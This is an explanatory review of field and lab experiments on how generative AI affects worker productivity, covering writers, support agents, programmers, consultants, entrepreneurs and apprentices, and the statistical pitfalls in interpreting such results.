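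The measure of occupational skill was the grade on the first task, which participants wrote before anyone was offered ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, people with low first grades gained one or two points and saved about ten minutes, while people with high first grades saved about as much time but kept the same grades. The correlation between first and second grades was 0.41 in the control group, where good writers tended to stay ahead, but only 0.14 in the ChatGPT group.

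The gap shrank largely because ChatGPT wrote the second text, so participants' own writing skill had little influence on the grade. A third of the group said they had submitted its first output unedited, and those who reported editing worked for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting the text in. Noy and Zhang also had the graders mark raw ChatGPT output, and participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher on average than the raw output did.

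*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. The firm gave some of them a tool built on GPT-3 that suggested replies. It introduced the tool agent by agent, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, as places in training sessions became available. Managers chose when each agent was trained, so this was not a randomized trial. The study compared the change in each agent's output after they got the tool with the change over the same months among agents without it.

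In a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer support agents with the AI tool resolved 15% more issues per hour. They ranked agents' skill by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, averaged over three months. The lowest-ranked fifth gained 0.5 resolutions per hour, or 36%, while the top fifth showed no significant change in speed and a small decline in quality. The study also split agents by months at the firm, which reflects both job skill and familiarity with the product. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 resolutions per hour, and those with more than a year gained nothing. Each split adjusts for the other, so lower skill alone does not explain the larger gains among new agents.

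Their explanation is that the AI passes on the practices of strong workers. Its developer trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The tool then suggested similar wording and solutions to everyone, which gave weak agents methods they had not known but offered top agents little beyond what they already did. Consistent with this, weak agents' messages came to resemble those of strong agents after the tool arrived.

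Some agents also seem to have learned from the suggestions. During software outages, agents who had used the tool for about three months still finished chats faster than before its introduction. But the gain appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, and they may have been quicker learners anyway. Outages were also rare, and the chats during them may have differed from other chats.

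This mechanism depends on how the tool was built. A general chatbot has not necessarily learned from a firm's best employees, and Noy and Zhang's participants could get a better grade without learning anything. AI may also harm top performers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, offers evidence that it can disrupt the best agents' workflows.

### A weaker version of the pattern among programmers

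Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three field experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. In 2022 and 2023 the companies gave randomly chosen developers early access to Copilot, which at the time mainly completed code as people typed. Among developers who used Copilot because they were given access, the estimated effect was 26% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) per week, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

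Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. The table shows the change in weekly pull requests for its developers, grouped by tenure, job level and output before the trial.

| Split | Complier effect, lower group | Complier effect, upper group | p-value for the difference | Intention-to-treat effect, lower group | Intention-to-treat effect, upper group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at Microsoft | +39% | +13% | 0.21 | +15% | −5% |
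| Job level | +40% | +7% | 0.13 | +13% | −8% |
| Earlier output | +33% | +24% | 0.65 | +11% | −3% |

None of the differences in complier effects is statistically significant. The smallest difference is for earlier output, the closest of these measures to skill. Time at Microsoft also reflects familiarity with the company's code. The job levels date from March 2023, six months after the trial began, so they are not strictly a moderator.

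The intention-to-treat differences are significant, with p-values of 0.01 or less. Cui and colleagues caution that these differences reflect both how many developers took up Copilot and how much it helped them. By the end of the data, 82% of the newer employees had tried it, compared with 72% of the longer-serving ones. Low uptake can shrink a positive effect towards zero but cannot make it negative, so uptake alone does not explain the negative estimates in the last column. Chance might explain them, since all three are within about 1.5 standard errors of zero. The standard error for all the Microsoft developers was 3.8 points, which implies about 5.4 for half of them.

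### Larger gains for stronger businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A random half received a GPT-4-based assistant that answered business questions over WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. The owners reported revenue and profit in three surveys before the trial and four during the two months after it began. The average effect was 0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16).

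The preregistered analysis plan included a split by earlier business performance. Owners below the median did worse with the assistant by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15), a loss of roughly 8% to 10% in revenue or profit. Owners above the median did better by 0.19 standard deviations, or about 15%, but the interval ran from −0.02 to 0.38. The difference between the groups was 0.27 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.48). Otis and colleagues also split owners by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT. The p-value for the performance split was 0.03 after correction for all three tests. That is stronger support than most subgroup results have, although earlier studies pointed in the opposite direction.

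Otis and colleagues changed their explanation for the gap between weaker and stronger business owners from one version of the paper to another. In February 2024 they argued that weaker owners had asked about harder problems, such as a shop close to bankruptcy. In a later version, they found no important difference in the questions or in the AI's answers, and attributed the gap to which advice owners acted on. Weaker owners were especially likely to cut prices and spend on advertising. Stronger owners picked changes that suited their business, such as a new detergent for a car wash or another source of power during blackouts. Both explanations came from exploratory analysis of the same trial, which did not randomize what owners asked or which advice they followed.

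Earlier revenue and profit are also imperfect measures of skill. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year, so a good location or some savings could have put someone in the upper half. Much of the advice cost money to carry out, and an owner with little capital might lose from a sensible investment that takes longer than two months to pay off. David Holtz, one of the researchers, nevertheless told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to get the most from AI.

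### Expertise inferred from transcripts

The evidence so far comes from chatbots and an early code-completion tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands by itself. It analyses about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Of the sessions with novices, 15% ended in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% of those with users rated intermediate or higher. The sessions compared were from the same month and similar in kind of work, estimated value, subject and type of occupation.

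A model rated each user's expertise from the transcript, without testing them. The rating was based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. It applies only to the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert without knowing how to program. Models also judged success from the transcript. Verified success required hard evidence as well, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation.

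Expertise and success are both rated from the same transcript, so the way a session went can influence the expertise rating. Suppose expertise makes no difference and 25% of sessions succeed. If the model labels the user a novice in 5% of successful sessions and 10% of unsuccessful ones, because people seem more confused when things go wrong, "novices" will succeed 14% of the time and everyone else 26%. That is close to the gap Anthropic reports. Its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but a stronger model reading the same transcripts could make the same mistake.

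Even if every rating were accurate, the data could not show who gained more from the agent, because they include no sessions without AI. If novices would have succeeded 1% of the time on their own and experts 20%, success rates of 15% and 33% with Claude would mean gains of 14 points for novices and 13 for experts. The data do show that experts succeed more often with the agent, which is useful for predicting what users will accomplish.

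Occupation mattered less than rated expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and others 29%, and the gap stayed about the same over the seven months. This may mean that agents have made a programming background less important but that knowledge of the problem is still valuable. But people outside software may choose easier projects, and these two percentages, unlike those for rated expertise, are not adjusted for the type or estimated value of the work.

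### Practice with AI tools

There is less evidence on whether practice with AI affects the gains. In the Kenyan trial, 36% of owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week, and Otis and colleagues detected no difference in gains between them and the other owners (p = 0.52). In customer support, most of the gain appeared in the first month. It rose slightly in the second month and changed little afterwards.

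Cui and colleagues compared developers' first three months with Copilot with later months. An analysis that compared adopters with others over time showed a gain in pull requests of 2% at first and 11% later, a pattern consistent with learning. But developers chose when to adopt Copilot, and their work may have been changing at the same time. The estimates that relied only on random assignment were about 32% in both periods, with standard errors of 18 and 22 points. They are too imprecise to confirm or rule out learning.

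### A disavowed study of materials scientists

One widely cited paper that seemed to show experts gaining more from AI should carry no weight. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which described a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper credited an AI tool with 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. It also reported that the top researchers gained most.

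The paper spread quickly, and Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service among those that cited it. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025) states that the university "has no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn, but did not disclose the outcome of its internal review, citing student privacy laws. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper thanks in a footnote, said that academic and public discussion should not rely on its findings.

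The disavowal removes one piece of evidence that top scientists gain more from AI, but it does not show that they gain less. Reviews written before May 2025 may therefore overstate the evidence that experts gain more.

### Points, ratios and errors

Even with sound data, the choice of scale can determine which group appears to gain more. Suppose AI raises novices' scores on a 100-question test from 20 to 40 and experts' scores from 60 to 80. Both groups gain 20 points. Novices gain more relative to their starting scores (100% versus 33%), but experts cut their errors by a larger share (50% versus 25%).

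| Measure | Novices | Experts | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| Score with AI divided by score without it | 2.0 | 1.33 | Novices |
| Reduction in wrong answers | 25% | 50% | Experts |
| Odds with AI divided by odds without it | 2.67 | 2.67 | Neither |

Many analyses of pass-or-fail results use the odds, which are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. All of these measures are valid. An employer paying for each correct answer would care about the points gained, while a hospital trying to prevent mistakes might care more about the reduction in wrong answers.

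Business results raise the same problem. Otis and colleagues measured revenue and profit in Kenyan shillings before converting them to standard deviations. At the start, monthly profits ranged from 2,650 shillings at the 5th percentile to more than 55,000 at the 95th. A 10% gain would be about 265 shillings for the smaller business and 5,500 for the larger one. If the assistant had raised every business's profits by the same percentage, an analysis in shillings would still have shown most of the benefit going to the strong businesses.

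The choice between points and percentages cannot explain the whole result in Kenya, however, because the weaker business owners lost money, and dividing by a different baseline changes the size of an effect but not its direction. Likewise, the top fifth of customer support agents showed no significant gain in resolutions per hour, and an effect of zero is zero in both points and percentages.

### Ceilings and floors

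A test can also be too easy to measure an expert's full improvement. Suppose AI improves everyone's writing by the equivalent of two points on a seven-point scale. A novice goes from 3 to 5. An expert who starts at 6 can only reach 7, so the recorded gain is one point. AI then appears to help novices twice as much as experts, although it helped both equally.

This might explain why Noy and Zhang's best writers did not get higher grades. But a limit on the quality of ChatGPT's text could produce the same result. If that text deserved a 5, a weak writer who pasted it in would improve and a strong writer would not, even on a scale that went up to 20. This limit would be a real part of the AI's effect. Counting how many texts got a 7 would help distinguish the two explanations. The finding that users scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output supports a limit in the AI. The best writers still saved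 about ten minutes, a benefit which the grades don't measure.

In customer support, a ceiling effect could limit gains in the resolution rate, which already averaged 82% before the tool was introduced. A ceiling is less likely to explain the lack of a gain in resolutions per hour, which has no fixed maximum, and it cannot explain why the best agents' resolution rate fell.

Hard tests, by contrast, can hide novices' gains when results are reported as pass or fail. If the pass mark is 60 and AI raises both groups' scores by 20 points, novices from 20 to 40 and experts from 50 to 70, only the experts pass. Pass rates would then show a benefit only for experts.

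### Low scorers who improve anyway

People who do badly on one test usually do better on the next, even if nothing about them has changed. A low score is partly bad luck, which seldom repeats in full, and high scorers tend to fall back for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If two tests have the same average and spread, the expected second score is

average + r × (first score − average)

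where r is the correlation between the tests. In Noy and Zhang's control group, r was 0.41. Someone who scored two points below average on the first task would therefore be expected to score only 0.82 points below average on the second, a gain of 1.18 points with no help from ChatGPT. An analyst who looked only at the ChatGPT group's before-and-after grades could mistake much of the low scorers' improvement for an effect of AI.

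A randomized control group solves this problem if the analyst sorts both groups by the same baseline. Low scorers in both groups were equally unlucky on average, so they rebound equally, and subtracting one group from the other removes the rebound. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, again assuming equal spreads, people who started two points below average ended up 0.82 points below their group's average without ChatGPT and 0.28 points below with it (0.14 × 2). ChatGPT therefore helped these low scorers about half a point more than it helped the average participant, and regression to the mean cannot explain that difference.

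Even with a proper control group, random error in the baseline test will usually make the difference in gains between weak and strong writers look too small, because it puts some writers in the wrong group. Suppose AI adds 20 points for weak writers and nothing for strong ones, but a quarter of the writers in each group belong in the other. The measured gains would be 15 points in the "weak" group and 5 in the "strong" one, a difference of 10 points instead of 20.

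A control group also doesn't remove the rebound if low scores affect who gets AI. If managers give the tool to people who have just had a bad month, those people would probably improve more than their colleagues even without it. The same bias appears if the analyst sorts the AI and control groups at different times or with different measures.

The customer-support study is vulnerable to regression to the mean because it groups agents by their performance just before they received the tool. Agents who never received it have no such date, so they can't be grouped in the same way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by plotting output before and after the tool arrived, and found that output rose at all skill levels. But a real gain from the tool can hide a decline among the top agents. Suppose the tool adds 0.3 resolutions per hour for everyone, while regression to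 the mean adds 0.2 for the weakest agents and subtracts 0.2 for the strongest. The weakest would gain 0.5 and the strongest 0.1, so both groups would improve, but the difference between their gains would be due entirely to regression to the mean.

Averaging performance over three months makes an error that large less likely. Splitting agents by months of employment guards against it better, because luck does not affect a hire date. New agents would also have improved quickly without AI, but the analysis adjusts for how output normally rises with time in the job. The finding that newcomers gained most is therefore more reliable than the 36% figure for the lowest-skilled fifth.

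### Which differences could be real

Noy and Zhang's trial and the Kenyan trial give the clearest contrast, because both randomized access to AI and compared groups sorted by the same baseline. Regression to the mean would have affected both arms of each trial equally, and neither a ceiling nor a change of scale would make weak business owners lose money. The contrast could still be due to chance, especially in Kenya, where the result comes from one trial and the gain among strong owners is uncertain. But a real difference is also plausible, because participants in the two trials had to do different things with the AI's output.

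The writers could submit ChatGPT's text unedited, so a weak writer got most of its benefit without having to judge it. The business owners received nearly two dozen suggestions on average and had to choose among them. Suppose half of the suggestions would raise profit by 15% and half would lower it by 15%. An owner who picks a good one 80% of the time gains 9% on average, while one who picks a good one 25% of the time loses 7.5%. Customer-support agents also had to decide which suggestions to use, but the developer had already trained their tool to favour replies that worked.

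The contrast between newer and longer-serving programmers could also be real, since it appears in pull requests and two other measures of output, but Microsoft's data are too noisy to confirm it. Anthropic's results do not show whether novices or experts gain more from a coding agent, because experts could succeed more often with one and still gain less.

If the weaker Kenyan owners lost money because they chose poorly among the suggestions, screening the advice before they see it should reduce their losses. If they lacked the money to follow the advice, screening for quality alone would help less. Holtz mentions some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice, but a coach might do this either by spotting bad suggestions or by steering owners away from good ones they can't afford.

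## Task type: why the same tool helps on some work and not on other work

Differences in the tasks, rather than the people, may explain part of the contrast between the writing and Kenyan trials. Studies that give similar people several kinds of task can test this more directly.

### How the mix of tasks sets the average

A study's average effect is a weighted mean of its effects on each type of task:

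average effect = w₁ × (effect on type 1) + w₂ × (effect on type 2) + …

Each weight w is one task type's share of the work, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a coding assistant cuts completion time by 40% when programmers write tests and increases it by 20% when they fix bugs in old code. Every task takes an hour without AI, and two teams do 100 tasks each.

| Team | Tests | Bug fixes | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change in completion time |
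|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 100 | 72 | −28% |
| B | 20 | 80 | 100 | 108 | +8% |

If two teams do different mixes of tasks, a trial at one could find a large time saving and a trial at the other a slowdown, even though the tool has the same effect on each type of task in both teams.

The right weights depend on the question. If a bug fix takes four hours and a test takes one, team A spends 80 hours on each type, and the tool cuts its total hours by 10%. The average of the 100 percentage changes is −28%. An employer who pays by the hour needs the change in total hours, but a regression on the logarithm of time, like METR's, gives every task equal weight and so comes closer to the average of the percentage changes.

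Trials rarely weight tasks by their share of ordinary work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* provides some of the missing information from a nationally representative survey that links workers' use of AI to detailed tasks. Use is widespread, but within most tasks fewer than half of workers use AI. The paper warns against relying on chat records instead, because analyses of them tend to group conversations into generic activities that span many occupations. But even good figures on AI use would leave out the work that people do without AI, which an employer considering a new tool also has to count.

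People can also change the average by choosing when to use the tool. If team B didn't use it for bug fixes, its result would go from +8% to −8%. But the programmers would have to know where the tool fails. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the observation that they often don't, because a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar one.

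### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on this problem and first appeared as a working paper in 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. One type of task was to develop and launch a new product, which took ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. The other was a brand-strategy case in which consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes. The researchers considered the product work inside the "frontier" of GPT-4's abilities and chose the brand case to lie outside it.

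Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarizes the results. On the product work, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks than those without it, worked about 25% faster and got quality ratings about 32% higher. On the brand case, 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also got the overview.

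GPT-4 had processed the numbers correctly but missed an insight in the interviews, and many consultants trusted its conclusion. If GPT-4 helped nobody who would have been wrong without it, then about one in six of the consultants who would have been right on their own got the answer wrong because of it (1 − 70.6/84.5). Under the same assumption, the share was nearly three in ten among those who had seen the overview.

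These results show that a tool can help professionals with one realistic assignment and harm them on another, but they don't show how often it does harm. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, explains in One Useful Thing's *centaurs and cyborgs* that the team had trouble finding a task that skilled people would do better than GPT-4. They chose one that exploited the model's blind spots so that it would give a wrong but convincing answer. The brand case is therefore closer to a stress test than to typical consulting work, and an average over the two assignments would mean very little.

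The two assignments differed in format as well as in how well GPT-4 could do them. One was open-ended and scored by human graders, while the other had a single right answer. The study also used only one case outside the frontier, so it can't show how much of the drop in accuracy was due to that case's particular spreadsheet and interviews.

### When the boundary moves

Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the brand case before the consultants started, so the comparison between those with and without GPT-4 is still sound. But whether a task is "outside the frontier" depends on how well a particular model performs it.

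Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, measured how much AI agents' performance can change in a short time. They gave agents 39 tasks from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which the agent has to run the code behind a scientific paper and report a result. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-5 solved 85% of the tasks and the later GPT-5.3-Codex solved 97%. Changing the software around the model made a larger difference. GPT-5.4 solved 95% in Codex CLI but only 51% in another program with the same reasoning setting. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved 82% in each of two programs, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, so someone who had learned where it fails in one program would have had to learn again in the other.

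The finding about GPT-4 and brand strategy is therefore weak evidence about brand strategy with current models. The way the consultants went wrong may well carry over, because any model that makes convincing mistakes could mislead people in the same way on the tasks it still gets wrong. A task label meant to last should describe the work itself, for example whether it requires combining figures with interview evidence.

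### Apprentices beyond their training

Germany's national curriculum for apprentices provides such a label. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (2026), Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested whether AI helps final-year IT apprentices with work they had never trained for. They randomly assigned 673 apprentices at twelve vocational schools to have either ChatGPT or no internet access. Everyone first did the same baseline task without AI. The apprentices then did one task from the curriculum and two that required skills from early-career software or network engineering, depending on their specialization.

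AI raised the apprentices' scores by 26 to 44 percentage points across the three tasks, roughly doubling their performance. On the two tasks beyond the curriculum, the gain was 26 to 31 points. The apprentices therefore benefited on tasks both within and beyond their training. The consultants benefited only on tasks within GPT-4's abilities, which is a different boundary, so the two results are consistent.

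The size of these gains partly reflects the control group's lack of internet access, which Brosch and colleagues cut off because apprentices take their vocational exams without it. At work, an apprentice without ChatGPT could search for an answer, so AI would probably add less. The tasks were also short. *New Technologies and Productivity* (2025), the experiment's public registration, allots 20 minutes to each. Some apprentices who failed without AI might have succeeded with a day to read the documentation.

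Gains tended to be larger on tasks where the control group did worse. As in the writing trial, the reason may be that the quality of ChatGPT's answers is limited, which would leave less to gain on tasks that apprentices already did well. The curriculum also did not fully predict who gained, since the largest effect was on the task that apprentices had trained for. Brosch and colleagues suggest that AI works especially well when combined with existing expertise, but there were so few tasks that the result could be due to something peculiar to that one.

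In a preregistered comparison, apprentices whose self-rated AI literacy was above the median generally gained more. The difference was mostly in questions about using AI effectively rather than understanding the technology. That fits the idea that practice with AI tools matters, but confident users may also be better at computing in general. The effects did not vary systematically with prior schooling.

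### Set exercises and people's own work

Most trials give every participant the same exercise, which makes completion times easy to compare. An early and much-cited example is *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). In 2022, the researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript and gave 45 of them Copilot. Among those who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a 56% reduction (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

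The exercise suited a code-completion tool. Participants wrote what the instructions called a "toy" server, which did not have to handle real network requests. They started from a template and could see the twelve tests the program had to pass. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so it rewarded only passing the tests quickly. Only 35 people in each group finished, so the two averages leave out ten people with Copilot and fifteen without. Random assignment does not guarantee that the remaining people in the two groups are comparable.

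*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) built on that exercise with a task closer to the normal work of Google's engineers. In the study, 96 of them were asked to add a logging service to ten existing files with 474 lines of code. They used the company's own editor and infrastructure, and had to search for code, update tests and build the result. About half had three AI features, which completed code as they typed, adapted pasted code, and wrote code from a description. The engineers with AI took about 21% less time, after adjustment for differences between engineers, but Paradis and colleagues describe the confidence interval as large.

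| Trial | Task | Code | Change in completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One small web server, set by the researchers | A template new to everyone | −56% |
| Paradis and colleagues | One logging service, set by the researchers | Unfamiliar files in the company's own codebase | About −21% |
| METR | 246 tasks from the developers' own lists | Projects they knew well | +19% |

The gains shrink and then reverse as the work becomes more realistic. Self-contained exercises probably overstate how much AI helps, because the instructions contain everything a programmer needs to know, whereas in a mature project much of that knowledge is unwritten. But the rows also differ in people, tools and year. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) has the same problem on a larger scale. It reports gains of about 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in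 field experiments, but these also used different workers and tools.

A cleaner test would give the same developers both a set exercise and tasks from their own backlog, and randomize access to the same AI tool for each. Differences in people or tools then couldn't explain a gap between the two effects. The test would still need more than one set exercise, since a different toy program might have produced an effect of −30% or −70%.

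### An average that cannot be divided by field

Besides testing agents alone, Nadgir and colleagues ran a small trial in which people tried to reproduce published results with and without an agent. They chose 20 papers, half from machine learning and half from the social sciences, and specified one number or finding to reproduce in each. Five of the authors each attempted ten papers, five with Codex CLI running GPT-5.4 and five with only web search, for a total of 50 sessions. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one with the agent and one without.

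The analysis allows for the fact that some papers are harder and some people faster:

log D = α + β·AI + γ_paper + δ_person + ε

D is the length of a session, and AI equals 1 if the person had the agent. Each paper has its own constant γ and each person their own δ, so β mainly compares sessions on the same paper after allowing for how quickly each person works. Manual sessions lasted an estimated 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent, so the agent was associated with a 53% reduction in completion time. The reported standard error implies a 95% interval of about 38% to 64%. The true saving may be larger, because five of the 25 manual sessions reached a three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did.

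Nadgir and colleagues decline to judge whether the agent helps more in machine learning or in the social sciences, and say that it might provide substantial uplift in only some of the fields. The standard error of β is 0.092, so by the rule for equal halves, the standard error of the gap between fields would be about 0.18. The trial could then reliably detect only a gap at least as wide as that between −63% in one field and −39% in the other. This is optimistic, because five people are too few to estimate the standard error precisely.

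More sessions would not solve the problem, because the two fields differ in how the papers were chosen. The machine-learning papers had won awards at major conferences, and the social-science papers came from a replication project that had already found their data available. A gap between the fields might therefore reflect how carefully prize-winning teams document their code. The time limit could also distort the comparison by hiding more of the agent's benefit on machine-learning papers, if most of the sessions that hit the limit were on those papers.

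The average has a weakness of its own, since the participants knew when they had the agent and were writing the paper about it.

### Tasks that people would not have attempted

Access to AI can also change what people try. Among the apprentices, AI raised the share who submitted any substantive answer. In each specialization, the increase was largest on the task where the control group did worst.

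Suppose half of the control group submits an answer and averages 60, while the rest score zero. With AI, 90% submit and average 65. The effect on the whole group is 28.5 points (58.5 − 30), but comparing submitted answers gives a difference of 5. That difference doesn't measure the effect of AI on people who would have submitted anyway, because the AI group's answers include some from weaker apprentices who would otherwise have submitted nothing. Brosch and colleagues avoid this problem in their main result by counting every apprentice. They also report that, among apprentices who submitted, those with AI scored higher. This is encouraging, but it no longer compares randomly assigned groups.

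Records of ordinary work omit the tasks people never start. Suppose a programmer completes ten one-hour tasks a week without AI. With AI, she does each of them in 48 minutes and also takes on five three-hour jobs that she would otherwise never have started. Her average time per task rises from 1 hour to about 1.5, so AI appears to have slowed her down, even though it sped up all her old work and let her do more. Researchers can prevent this error by having participants list their tasks before AI is assigned, as METR did, although participants may then keep some tasks off the list.

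### Speed, quality and scope

Finishing faster is a gain only if the result is as good as before. Peng and colleagues note that they did not examine code quality, which AI could raise by suggesting better code or lower by making programmers less attentive. A program can pass twelve visible tests and still be insecure or hard for someone else to change later.

Time spent on repairs can cancel the time AI saves on a first draft. If AI cuts the first draft from 60 minutes to 45, but the share of drafts that need an hour's repair rises from 10% to 40%, the average total time rises from 66 minutes to 69. A trial that timed only the first draft would show a 25% reduction, even though total time rose by about 5%.

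Completion time can also miss part of the work's purpose. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, Nadgir and colleagues' participants reported that the agent did everything after setup. This saves effort for someone who only wants to know whether the code produces the published number. Researchers who reproduce a paper to understand its data or methods may lose much of the benefit. The trial did not measure understanding or assess whether the results were correct, though at least one attempt matched the published value for 18 of the 20 papers.

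The experiment with apprentices tested their understanding immediately after each task with four questions about the material, which they answered without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT did no worse than those who hadn't, and they did better on several tasks. These questions don't measure how much the apprentices remembered later.

Researchers can control for quality by timing the work, including repairs, until it meets a fixed standard, or by having graders score every result without knowing who used AI. Scope is harder to hold constant outside a set exercise. A developer with AI may add documentation or tests that she would otherwise have skipped, and whether the extra time is wasted depends on whether anybody wanted them.

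### Testing a classification of tasks

To test whether AI helps more with one type of task than another, researchers have to label the tasks before they assign AI. If they instead label tasks "complex" after seeing poor results on them, AI will appear to fail on complex tasks even if it doesn't. The apprentice experiment avoided this bias by registering one medium-skilled and two high-skilled tasks in advance, and METR avoided it by splitting tasks by the time savings that developers had forecast beforehand. Reviews that sort published experiments into simple and complex tasks are more prone to this bias, since the reviewers can usually see how each experiment turned out.

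Each type also needs several tasks. Suppose AI's effect varies from task to task within a type, with a standard deviation of τ. If a study uses m tasks of each type, the gap between the two types' average effects has a standard error of at least

√(τ²/m + τ²/m) = τ√(2/m)

however many people take part. Hiring more participants measures the effect on the chosen tasks more precisely, but it does nothing about the luck involved in choosing them. If τ is 10 percentage points and there is one task of each type, the standard error is 14 points, and two arbitrary tasks of the same type would often differ by as much. Reliably detecting a true gap of 20 points would take about four tasks of each type, and a gap of 10 points would take about 16. By this standard, one brand case is too few to represent work outside GPT-4's abilities, and one curriculum task per specialization is too few to represent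 an apprenticeship. The same arithmetic applies to trials that compare different laboratory procedures.

These formulas treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger body of work. To generalize, researchers have to define that body of work and draw tasks from it, but few do. Nadgir and colleagues came fairly close. They gave each person choosing papers a random portion of the source list, in random order, and that person took the first ones that qualified. But a paper qualified only if its code was in Python or R, its data were freely available and the computation would probably take less than 45 minutes. The 53% saving therefore applies, at best, to papers whose code and data are already in good order.

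## Amount of use inside randomized trials

If AI makes people better at a task, we might expect the people who use it most to gain most. Epidemiologists reason the same way about harmful exposures. In *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture on how to tell causes from mere associations, Austin Bradford Hill (1965) advised researchers always to look for a dose-response curve. In his main example, yearly deaths from lung cancer rose from 0.07 per 1,000 among non-smoking doctors to 0.57 among those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more.

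A gradient like this supports causation only if no other cause of the outcome rises along with the dose. Hill argued that any rival explanation for lung cancer would have to be a feature of life so closely tied to the amount people smoked that it should be easy to detect. He was less confident about coronary thrombosis, which killed smokers at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers, because diet or lack of exercise might go along with smoking and explain a difference of that size. He also thought that none of his nine criteria, including the gradient, could prove or disprove causation alone. Rival explanations are easy to find in studies of AI use, because skill, motivation and task difficulty can all affect both how much people use a tool and how well they do.

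### Random access, chosen use

Most trials of AI randomize access and let participants decide how much to use it, so randomization does not usually remove these rival explanations. In *Generative AI in Action*, an experiment at Alibaba, the company gave 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents an assistant that suggested replies. On an average day, an agent with access used a suggestion in 28.7% of chats, but 17.9% of these agents never used one and 6.2% used one in every chat. Agents used the assistant more if they were newer or had lower customer ratings before the experiment, and less when they were handling more chats at once. A comparison of heavy and light users would therefore partly reflect differences in skill, experience and workload.

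Heavy users may do better because the AI helped them, or because able or motivated people use a new tool more and would have done better than others even without it. People are also probably more likely to keep using the AI if their first few prompts work than if they get nonsense. An analyst can adjust for ability if the researchers measured it before the work started, but no measurement taken then can show whose first prompts will happen to work.

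Heavy users may also do worse, because people ask for more help when they are stuck. Suppose AI cuts completion time by 20% on every task. People send two prompts on easy tasks, which take 50 minutes without AI and 40 with it, and ten prompts on hard tasks, which take 150 minutes without AI and 120 with it. In a plot of time against prompts, the ten-prompt tasks take three times as long as the two-prompt tasks, although AI sped up both by the same percentage. These biases can cancel out, so a flat line does not show that the amount of use makes no difference.

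### Patients who took their placebo

The best-known warning against such comparisons comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs in heart attack survivors. In 1980, its researchers reported on one of the drugs, clofibrate. The table shows the share of patients who died within five years, taken from the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*.

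| Assigned to | Took at least 80% of their pills | Took fewer | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 19.4% |

Patients who took their pills faithfully died much less often than those who did not, whether the pills were clofibrate or placebo. The placebo is very unlikely to have caused this difference, so the first row alone is not strong evidence for clofibrate. Faithful patients may have had healthier habits, or sicker patients may have found it harder to keep taking pills. The researchers adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, and the gap barely shrank. A later trial of aspirin found the same pattern. In its placebo group, 5.1% of patients who took their pills faithfully died, compared with 22.0% of those who did not.

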